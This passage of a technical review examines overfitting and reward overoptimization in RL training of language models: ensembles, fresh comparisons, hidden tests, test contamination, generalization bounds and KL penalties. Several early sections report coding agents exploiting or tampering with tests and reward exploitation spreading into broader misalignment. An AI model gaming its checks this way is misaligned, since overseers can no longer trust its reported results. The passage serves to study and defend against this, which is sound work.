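Such behavior is hard to count because a program that exploits the tests may look like a legitimate solution. One approach is to give agents tasks with no legitimate solution, so that any pass must come from exploiting the tests. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Zhong and colleagues found that coding agents often exploit the tests on such tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead plants known loopholes in the files around an ordinary task, so that a program can detect each time an agent uses one.

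Some evidence suggests that the habit of exploiting rewards persists and spreads. Zhang cites experiments by Beigi and colleagues in which the rate of exploitation fell to 3% under a correct reward, but the model kept the ability it had learned. Zhang also cites a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that a model that learns to exploit its rewards can become misaligned much more broadly. Zhang's own models wrote honest but faulty programs, so their results provide little evidence about this risk.

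### Ensembles of reward models

If one reward model overrates an output by chance, another may not. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, differing only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$R = \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_5) - \lambda\,\mathrm{var}(R_1,\dots,R_5)$$

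Suppose four reward models score an output 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and a fifth scores it 5.0. Using the average as the reward gives 2.6, so the policy still benefits from the fifth model's mistake. Using the lowest score gives 1.9, and the disagreement penalty with λ = 0.5 also brings the reward down to about 1.9.

When Coste and colleagues used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 outputs, the final true score was about 30% higher than with single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Averaging the scores did not prevent overoptimization with the noisy labels, but taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented it in both cases. Under PPO, these two methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it while barely lowering the true score. A single reward model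 needed a penalty weight 20 times as large.

An ensemble cannot correct a mistake that all its members share. If the comparisons always favored longer answers, all five models are likely to overrate length, and comparing their scores will not reveal the error. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles work better when their members are pretrained separately, which takes much more compute. The paper reduces the compute needed by giving all members the same underlying network and a separate final layer each, but this may also make them share more errors.

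### Reward models that generalize better

Another fix is to make the reward model more reliable on unfamiliar outputs. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model as the reward model in two stages. It first learned to write pairs of responses to a prompt, without labels showing which was better. It then learned from labeled comparisons to identify the better response. In this second stage, the training target gave 10% of the probability to the other response, which discouraged overconfidence.

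During PPO, the model scores each output by comparing it with the policy's most likely response. It compares them in both orders, and the reward is the average probability it assigns to the new output being better. The reward therefore lies between 0 and 1, so no single mistake can produce an enormous score.

The table compares 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on the same labeled comparisons. The first two columns show how often each model identified the better response on held-out comparisons and on RewardBench, which contains different kinds of comparisons. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred outputs from the policy trained with that reward model to those of a fixed baseline system.

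| Reward model | Held-out comparisons (%) | RewardBench (%) | Policy's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring, with regularization | 72.7 | 77.4 | 5.32 |
| Names the better response | 66.8 | 80.0 | 6.75 |
| The same, with some weights frozen | 65.4 | 82.6 | 8.01 |
| The same, with label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 8.82 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 12.63 |

The policy's win rate before PPO was 4.56%. The reward model with the best accuracy on held-out comparisons produced the weakest policy, so held-out accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward model withstands optimization. RewardBench accuracy was a better guide, though five models are too few to establish a general rule.

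During PPO with the other reward models, the proxy score rose while the score from a separate judge model soon began to fall. With GRAM, both scores rose throughout. One policy trained on a standard reward model answered a request for song lyrics by repeating the same few words. GRAM's advantage is large in relative terms, but the judges were all learned models, and the scores might have declined with longer training.

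### Fresh comparisons

The reward model's errors grow because the policy leaves the region that the comparisons cover. A developer can collect new comparisons where the policy has moved and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that covering the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the true score by *bd* log *k* compared with a single round. In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the score at *d* = 10.3 from 3.1 to 7.4. The prediction assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up.

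In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the pairs, and the team trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

Fresh comparisons helped. In the first round, the true score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive at similar distances, even for reward models trained only on the latest comparisons. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds did less well, so the advantage of pooling came partly from having more data. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

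The best results came from restarting each round from the original supervised model. Policies that continued from the previous round did badly, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The 2022 prediction assumes that each round ends after the policy has moved only a short distance, so this result does not refute it. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round, long enough for the first policy to overoptimize, and later reward models could not correct this. By then the continued policies also produced less varied outputs, which gave the optimizer less variation to learn from.

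### Several rewards at once

A flaw in one reward matters less if the output must also score well on others. *Diffusion-DRF* tests this with three groups of questions about whether each video matches the prompt, obeys physics and looks good.

Training on any one group lowered the VBench-2.0 score from the base model's 52.99 to between 51.81 and 52.45. Training on any two groups raised it to between 53.20 and 53.92, and training on all three raised it to 55.38. Repeated runs of the full method varied by only about 0.3 points. The written explanations also helped, as training on the yes-or-no answers alone gave 53.30.

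In a blind comparison, human judges preferred the new videos 29% of the time and the base model's 17%, with ties in the rest. But the same vision-language model answers all the questions, using only 10 of a video's 49 frames, so every group shares its blind spots. The method also needs a real video to match each training caption, and the gain disappeared without one. Its best checkpoint took about three times as much computing time as VideoAlign's.

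### Hidden tests

For code, the corresponding fix is to add tests that the policy cannot see or predict. Zhang's stronger tests removed the inflated reward but improved held-out performance by at most a fraction of a point. They would matter more for a policy that had started to exploit the weaker tests. In Helff and colleagues' experiment with renamed trains, changing the checker prevented a shortcut that the otherwise identical model used increasingly often.

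Stronger tests take more resources to build and run, so it helps to know which tasks need them. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This count predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The method still requires stronger tests for comparison, and it finds only mistakes the model already makes, not tricks the model may learn later.

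Agents that can edit files and run commands could also tamper with the tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, rebuilds the agent's program from source and runs it under an account that can neither read the expected outputs nor change the reward. The agent gets no reward for a step if fewer tests run than the step specifies, so it cannot pass by preventing tests from running. Some of the official tests are public, so an agent could copy their answers into its code. The benchmark therefore adds altered versions whose correct outputs the agent has never seen, such as Ethereum tests with different account balances.

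## Tests and mathematical guarantees of generalization

Developers usually check for overfitting to the training prompts by scoring the policy on held-out ones. If a policy would solve 74% of all problems of a given kind, its score on 500 of them chosen at random will usually fall between 70% and 78%.

A held-out score cannot reveal a fault that the test shares with training, such as a flawed reward or a single prompt format, even if the test has unlimited problems. The score is too high if the developer used it to choose the checkpoint, or if the base model's pretraining data included the test problems.

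### Training on the test set as a comparison

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, argue that held-out scores no longer reveal much about reinforcement learning. They trained one policy on a benchmark's training split and another, the *oracle*, on the test split itself, then scored both on the test split. The *Oracle Performance Gap* (OPG) is the difference as a share of the oracle's score:

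$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}}$$

The table shows percentage scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. DeepScaler contains competition maths problems, and HeadQA contains questions from Spanish medical exams.

| Benchmark | Untuned model | GRPO, training split | GRPO, test split | Supervised, training split | Supervised, test split |
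|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | 42.00 | 64.20 |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 75.36 | 79.04 |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 23.51 | 36.76 |
| HeadQA | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 35.52 | 52.24 |

On MATH, the OPG was −0.05% for GRPO and 34.58% for supervised training. For reinforcement learning, it stayed below 1.6% when the team replaced GRPO with DAPO, used a Llama model, changed the KL penalty or sampling settings, or tested other kinds of reasoning. Training on a tenth of the MATH training split gave almost the same score as training on all of it, 73.64%.

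Chen and colleagues' result is good evidence that this training caused little overfitting to the sample. They conclude that testing on unseen problems is no longer enough to measure generalization, but a policy that generalizes perfectly to new problems from its training distribution should also have an OPG of zero. The result therefore does not by itself show a fault in the benchmark.

The oracle is also a weak standard. Chen and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on what memorization can achieve, but after five epochs of training it solved only 74% of the problems it had trained on, so it had not memorized them. In the 20-epoch run on MATH described earlier, training and test scores also rose together for five epochs and separated only afterwards, so training the oracle longer might have produced a larger OPG.

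In the supervised comparison, training on the MATH training split lowered the model's score from 68.80% to 42.00%, and even training on the test split left it below the untuned model. The large OPG therefore comes from training that damaged the model, and is weak evidence of how much well-tuned supervised training would overfit. On HeadQA, the supervised oracles' scores match those of the untuned models to the last digit at both model sizes, which may be a reporting error.

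### Harder problems

Chen and colleagues also argue that average scores hide failures on hard problems. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort MATH problems into five difficulty levels and trained a separate policy on each level. Averaged across all levels, the 7-billion-parameter policies scored between 78.6% and 80.1%. But on the hardest level, the policy trained on that level scored 64.0%, while the one trained on the easiest level scored 52.0%.

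These scores come from the training problems, so the policy that scored 64.0% had already trained on its test problems. In a separate experiment with unseen problems, the policy trained on the hardest level scored 52.5% at that level, while the untuned model and the policy trained on the easiest level both scored 50.0%. Training on the hardest level thus raised the score by 12 points on problems the policy had seen and by 2.5 on new ones, which looks like ordinary overfitting.

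The 3-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern, gaining 3 points on seen problems and 25 on unseen ones. The unseen scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 problems per level. The team also chose checkpoints by their average score on this same test. The data are too noisy to establish either pattern.

### Distance from the training problems

In another test, Chen and colleagues converted 44,785 problems into vectors with a sentence encoder, a network that places texts with similar meanings close together. They trained policies on 2,000 problems near the center of one cluster and sorted the rest into five bins by distance from those 2,000. Each evaluation used 80 problems from one bin. The table shows the change in score relative to the untuned model, in percentage points.

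| Model | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues take the negative values as evidence that narrow training harms performance on distant problems, but a loss of 2.5 points is two problems out of 80. If the larger policy stopped solving five problems and started solving three others, for example, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 73% of the time.

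The steady decline is better evidence than the last bin. Five unrelated numbers would fall in descending order once in 120 times, and both models show that order, though they share the same test problems. The benefit of training therefore probably faded with distance, but the decline doesn't make it likely that training did harm. Because the experiment lacks a policy trained on 2,000 varied problems, we can't tell whether the narrow training set caused the decline or the distant problems were harder to improve on.

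### Changed rules

The last of these tests changes a mathematical rule and states the new rule in the problem. For example, to count the divisors of 12, one normally factors it as 2² × 3, adds one to each exponent, and multiplies the results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. A rewritten problem defines the number of divisors as the sum of those results instead, which gives 3 + 2 = 5. The trained policy factored 12 correctly but answered 6.

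The 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 74.8% on standard problems to 41.2% on rewritten ones, and the smaller policy's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policies recite familiar rules instead of reasoning from new ones. The examples support this for some answers, but the comparison omits the untuned models' scores on the rewritten problems. Those models may have done at least as badly, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning caused the drop. In the card game with changed values, reinforcement learning slightly improved accuracy under the new rule.

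Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the problems, and its rewriting may also have caused some of the drop. Three doctoral students checked 50 rewritten problems and judged about 93% of them unambiguous and 95% solvable. Ambiguous and unsolvable problems are too rare to explain a 34-point drop, but the students' criteria did not include whether Gemini's answers were correct. One published example defines speed as time divided by distance but gives the answer in kilometres per hour.

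### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A test set also loses its value if the base model has already seen it. Suspicion about the popular maths benchmarks grew after Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness in *Spurious Rewards*. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Output that earns the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
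|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untuned model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the untuned model favored | 24.1 |
| Any output, with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any output with something in an answer box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the random and wrong rewards. A large gain on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that a new reward or training method works, unless the study includes a random-reward control or another model family.

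Random rewards should have no systematic effect under a plain policy gradient, because every output's advantage averages zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect they observed to *clipping*, a feature of GRPO that stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen too far above its value before the update, often by 20%. On balance, clipping favors tokens that were already likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6, but a token with a probability of 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so the upper limit never restrains it.

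Shao and colleagues identified one behavior that training strengthened in this way. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were random or wrong. If both accuracies stayed the same, using code in every answer would raise overall accuracy only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. That is just over half of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards, so the rest would need another explanation.

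Part of a reported gain could come from an understated starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores that several reinforcement-learning papers reported for untuned models with official or standardized results. They argued that poor evaluation of the untuned model can make training look more effective than it was.

### Test problems in the pretraining data

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked directly for leaked test problems. They gave models only the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether the models could write the rest word for word, and whether they reached the right answer. The version of LiveMathBench they used was released after Qwen2.5-Math.

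| Model and benchmark | Rest of problem reproduced (%) | Right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The first row is very hard to explain unless the Qwen model's pretraining data contained many of the MATH-500 problems. The model also completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but none from AIME 2025. This affects many of the results described earlier, including the rise from 36.0% to 73.6% after training on one problem, because they used Qwen2.5-Math models and MATH-500.

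Wu and colleagues also found that the untuned model scored much higher without its official chat template, and that much of its apparent gain from training only brought it back to that level. They still conclude that the gains from random rewards come mainly from memorized test problems.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorized answers inside language models. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with wrong rewards, it found the correct answers to MATH-500 problems more predictable, but the full text of problem and answer less predictable. In a Llama model, both became less predictable. Yan and colleagues then found a group of middle layers where changing the activity of certain neurons strengthened or weakened the effect.

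Their way of choosing problems weakens this evidence. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so any newly solved question counted as memorized. They also classed MinervaMath as contaminated because its scores changed so much, yet in Wu and colleagues' test the same model could complete only 0.37% of MinervaMath problems.

### Fresh and generated problems

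Problems that did not exist when pretraining ended cannot have leaked into it. AIME allows a simple comparison because it has new problems every year. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points on AIME 2024 when trained with either random or wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's data ended, the gains from all rewards except those for correct answers ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each set has only 30 problems, so this difference is suggestive at most.

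A program can generate far more problems. Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations and between 1 and 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of one length and tested it on 300 others. The answers are often long decimals, so they replaced the right-or-wrong reward with partial credit for a close answer *a* to a problem whose true answer is *b*:

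$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training with this reward steadily improved the model until its average exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untuned model. Random rewards brought small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. Reversing the reward quickly ruined performance.

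For Qwen, this result fits the view that random rewards help by bringing out memorized answers. But besides being new to the model, long decimal arithmetic is a different kind of task from MATH-500, and it may offer fewer useful habits to strengthen, such as setting out a word problem in code.

Later work shows that random rewards can help without any leaked test problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its original training on newly generated arithmetic word problems. The checkpoint from the end of general pretraining initially solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. A checkpoint from soon after the developers switched to data chosen for quality and particular tasks started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from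 random rewards. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

The effect of random rewards was unreliable. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The averages are a fairer measure than the best run, because picking the best run would require knowing the right answers.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the question in every training prompt with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the score of the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, no evaluation score exceeded 23%. Training probably strengthened a way of responding that the model had already learned, because it could not have learned to solve problems from meaningless questions.

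*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes that random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers in a stronger model because it produces fewer of them. This explanation for the gains from random rewards does not rely on leaked problems or clipping. The paper also reports that its training problems do not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but leaked *test* problems could inflate the scores even if all the training problems were new. Mao and colleagues found that when two OLMo checkpoints trained on identical outputs with identical random rewards, the later checkpoint gained more, so the share of wrong outputs cannot be the whole cause.

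*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the cause an open question because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings. Testing on new problems can settle the narrower question of whether a high score depends on remembered test answers. The new problems should match the old ones in difficulty and format, and the untuned model should take the same test. This method cannot rule out that the model saw many similar problems in pretraining.

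### A guarantee computed from the training prompts

Zhu and colleagues take a mathematical approach. From a policy's score on its training prompts, they calculate a minimum for its average reward on all prompts from the same distribution. Let *m* be the number of training prompts, *n* the number of outputs sampled per prompt, *C* the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the model, and δ the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. For rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee is

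$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J_{m,n}(\pi) - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here *J* is the true average and *Ĵ* the measured training score. The subtracted part is the *penalty*. This is a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), and most of it follows from a short argument:

1. Suppose someone fixed the policy before drawing the prompts. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that its training score exceeds its true average by more than *t* is at most *e*^(−2*mt*²).
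2. Training instead picks the policy after seeing the prompts. If *C* bits describe the change, training picked from 2^*C* possible policies, and any of them might have looked good by luck.
3. To keep the total risk below δ, allow each possible policy a risk of δ/2^*C*. Setting *e*^(−2*mt*²) equal to this and solving gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The term 2 ln *C* accounts for descriptions of different lengths, and 1/√*n* accounts for the error from sampling a limited number of outputs. In general, the argument divides the risk according to a *prior*, a probability distribution over policies chosen without looking at the training data. Zhu and colleagues' prior favors policies with short descriptions. The bound does not depend on how training found the policy.

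Random sampling complicates the argument because each policy draws its tokens from different probabilities. Zhu and colleagues solve this with the *Gumbel-max trick*. For each possible token, a program draws a random number from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. The program then outputs the token with the largest sum.

Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, with logarithms −0.36 and −1.20. Adding the random numbers 0.2 and 1.5 gives −0.16 and 0.30, so the sampler picks the second token, which has the larger sum. The probability of picking the first token is still exactly 0.7, as in ordinary sampling. But the random numbers no longer depend on the policy, so a program could draw them all before training. The prompt, the random numbers and the policy then determine each output, so the counting argument applies.

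With 10,000 prompts, a very large number of outputs per prompt and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the three terms under the square root for a change of 100 bits are 69.3, 9.2 and 3.7. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.0041, and the square root of that is 0.064.

| Size of the change | Penalty | Guarantee for a training score of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.064 | 0.736 |
| 7,726 bits | 0.52 | 0.28 |
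| 160 million bits | 74 | −73 |

The last row is for an ordinary adapter with 10 million trained parameters of 16 bits each. Its guarantee that the reward is at least −73 is *vacuous*, because the reward is always between 0 and 1. The policy may still generalize well, but the bound cannot show it.

### Compressing the change to the model

A useful guarantee therefore needs a very short description of what training changed. Zhu, Alur and Kang, in *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, estimate that about 500,000 prompts and a penalty of 0.1 leave room for only a few kilobytes. They meet this limit in three stages:

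1. Train a *teacher* with RLVR and an ordinary LoRA adapter.
2. Train a *student*, a copy of the same base model with only 3,984 adjustable numbers, to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own outputs.
3. Round each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values and compress the resulting list.

For mathematics, the compressed list takes 7,642 bits. The five values take another 80, and 4 more record the rounding scheme, for a total of 7,726 bits, or slightly less than a kilobyte. Everything else needed to rebuild the student comes from the base model or settings fixed in advance.

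The experiments used Qwen3.5-4B with 64 outputs per prompt. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues measured the training score on 4,096 of the prompts, which adds about 0.02 to the penalty. The penalties in the table follow from their formula and the listed sizes.

| Subject | Training prompts | Size of the change, in bits | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.11 |
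| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.08 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.08 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.06 |

This explains Zhu and colleagues' headline result that the guarantees lie within 6 to 11 points of the students' measured accuracy. The measured accuracy is the training score, and the distance between it and the guarantee is the penalty. The penalty depends on the number of prompts and the size of the change, so it does not measure how much accuracy the students lose on new prompts, and that loss could be close to zero.

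The guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 points higher than the untuned model's. Training must have taught the students something that carries over to new prompts, unless the guarantees failed, which had a 5% chance of happening. The margin was largest for database queries, where the untuned model scored only about 5%. The checker for this task requires the final query to be inside special tags, so part of the gain may be correct formatting.

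The students' success also supports the view that reinforcement learning mainly brings out skill the base model already has, because a change of less than a kilobyte can hold very little new mathematics. However, the students learned from teachers with much larger adapters, and training the small adapter directly with RLVR lowered the guarantee by about 15 points on average.

### What the guarantee leaves out

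The guarantee covers only the compressed student, not the teacher. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues have tested the method only on models with up to 4 billion parameters, and larger models may be harder to compress this far without losing accuracy.

Setting aside prompts for testing gives a similar guarantee with much less work. If training never used the test prompts, the number of possible policies no longer matters and the terms with *C* disappear. With 500 test prompts, many outputs for each and 95% confidence, the penalty is about 0.061 for a model of any size. That is as small as the best penalty in the table, and it applies to the teacher too. The PAC-Bayes bound is more useful when a developer cannot spare any prompts for testing, or to explain why a policy with a short description should generalize.

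Both guarantees apply to the reward as the checker measures it, so they bound the generalization gap but not the proxy gap. They also cover only average success, so they cannot detect a loss of rare solutions that lowers Pass@256.

Most importantly, the bound does not cover changes in the inputs, because it assumes that training and future prompts are independent draws from one distribution. For example, the database queries cover 16,583 databases, so the guarantee applies to new queries from the same mixture but not to queries on a company's own database. It also does not cover live services that behave differently after deployment. A policy that has learned to follow one prompt format or always treat a king as 10 could satisfy the bound and still fail when the format or rule changes.

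To get a guarantee for different inputs, a developer needs prompts from the new distribution and a way to check the answers. Zhu and colleagues tested each student this way on the three subjects it wasn't trained on. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the untuned model's measured accuracy. The student trained on mathematics did best, with a guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the untuned model's accuracy. The student trained on database queries had a guaranteed accuracy on mathematics 4 points below the untuned model's.

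## Regularizing the policy

A held-out test can detect overfitting but not prevent it. To prevent it, developers use *regularization*, which limits how closely training can fit the policy to its rewards. The best-known method is the KL penalty, which most RLHF systems use and many RLVR systems have dropped.

### The KL penalty and its solution

Let π be the policy, π_ref a fixed *reference model* (usually the base model) and β the weight of the penalty. For each training prompt *x*, the penalized objective is

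$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own outputs. Lambert finds the best policy by rewriting the objective as

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

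where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π\*. It multiplies each output's reference probability by *e*^(*r*/β) and then normalizes.

Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs. The first has a reference probability of 10% and a reward of 1, and the second has a reference probability of 90% and a reward of 0. With β = 1, the first output's weight becomes 0.10 × 2.72 = 0.272 and the second's stays at 0.90, so the first output's probability rises to 0.272/1.172, or about 23%.

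| β | Final probability of the rewarded output | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 76% | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

Outputs with the same reward get the same multiplier, so they keep their relative probabilities. If two correct methods start at 6% and 4%, their ratio remains 3 to 2. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the policy collapses without the penalty to whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start. In theory, even a very small penalty preserves the rarer solutions that Pass@k measures.

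The penalty also preserves mistakes. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, the ratio of its probability to the right answer's stays the same as in the reference model. If the reference model is imperfect, some probability stays on outputs that receive no reward, as the table shows. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a variant that separates the total probability of correct outputs from how the policy divides it among them, which removes this leftover probability at the optimum.

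Real training only approximates the solution because a program must estimate the KL divergence from sampled outputs. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the gradient depends on which estimate is used and whether it goes in the reward or the loss. One common estimate is log(π/π_ref) for the sampled tokens. Subtracting it from the reward gives the right gradient on average. Adding it to the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty contributes only noise. This happens because automatic differentiation ignores how a change in the policy alters which outputs it samples. GRPO normally uses a different estimate in the loss. With that estimate, training is stable but does not optimize the stated objective exactly.

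### What the penalty misses on other prompts

Training applies the penalty only on training prompts. The reward and the penalty affect the model's responses to unseen prompts only through the shared weights, and the penalty's effect on those responses is not guaranteed to offset the reward's.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) measured this influence in a model small enough that every probability could be computed. The model multiplied single digits, with 64 prompts and 100 possible answers. For each prompt, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the wrong answer held 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers, averaged over prompts. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because the other prompts penalized the same answer. When all prompts accepted the same wrong answer,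 the share after training averaged 16.0%, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. When each prompt had its own copy of the model, the share no longer depended on how many prompts accepted the same wrong answer.

A KL penalty removed the useful part of this influence. When every wrong answer on one prompt was accepted, raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level and lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

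Even a small KL divergence can allow a serious failure. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, the starting model behaved as each character about half the time. A model that always behaves as Alice at most doubles the probability of any output, so its KL divergence from the starting model is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. With β = 0.001, the penalty is at most 0.0007. Yet this model refuses every question under label B. Computing the penalty on label B as well would not help much, because the divergence there is also at most 0.69 nats.

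### Dropping the penalty or moving the reference

Early RLHF systems adjusted β automatically. According to Lambert, the first to use language models set a target KL divergence and raised β by up to 2% per update when the divergence exceeded the target. Later systems mostly use a small fixed β, and many RLVR systems omit the KL penalty.

*DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. It also replaces the learned reward model with an answer checker, which leaves the policy less to exploit. In experiments described in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a policy trained with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.001 moved back toward the reference in the second stage of training and its AIME 2024 score stopped improving, so the released models used β = 0.

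GRPO makes such a stall more likely. When all the rollouts for a prompt are correct, their advantages are zero but the penalty still applies. As the policy masters more prompts, the penalty becomes a larger part of each update.

Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 train without a KL penalty, and that in TMax, a recipe for agents that use a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward. In long agent episodes, the more pressing problem is that the program generating the rollouts and the program updating the weights assign different probabilities to the same tokens. Newer methods ignore tokens where the two probabilities differ too much, which keeps updates reliable without holding the policy near its base model.

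*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, argues for keeping a very small penalty (β = 0.0001), on the grounds that the case against it applies mainly to base models without supervised fine-tuning, whereas the report's starting model could already write coherent reasoning. When validation scores fell or stopped rising, the team replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the same *reference reset* in ProRL, where it is used so that the accumulated distance from a fixed reference does not dominate the objective.

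In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. Each round multiplies an output's weight by *e*^(*r*/β), so *i* rounds multiply it by *e*^(*ir*/β), the same result as a single round with a penalty of β/*i*. With β = 1, the probability of the rewarded output in the earlier example rises from 10% to 23%, then 45%, then 69% over three rounds.

In practice, resets can work better than a fixed β. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and scored the summaries with a separate gold reward model. Resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, which no fixed β matched. They also helped two of the other three models.

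A moving reference can also drift along with a failing policy. *Think over Trajectories* (2026) fine-tunes a video generator to draw travel routes. Penalizing divergence from the previous policy made its drawings deteriorate further, while penalizing divergence from a fixed reference preserved their quality. However, the moving reference in that paper changed with every update, and the NVIDIA team reset theirs only occasionally.

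### Results on unseen prompts

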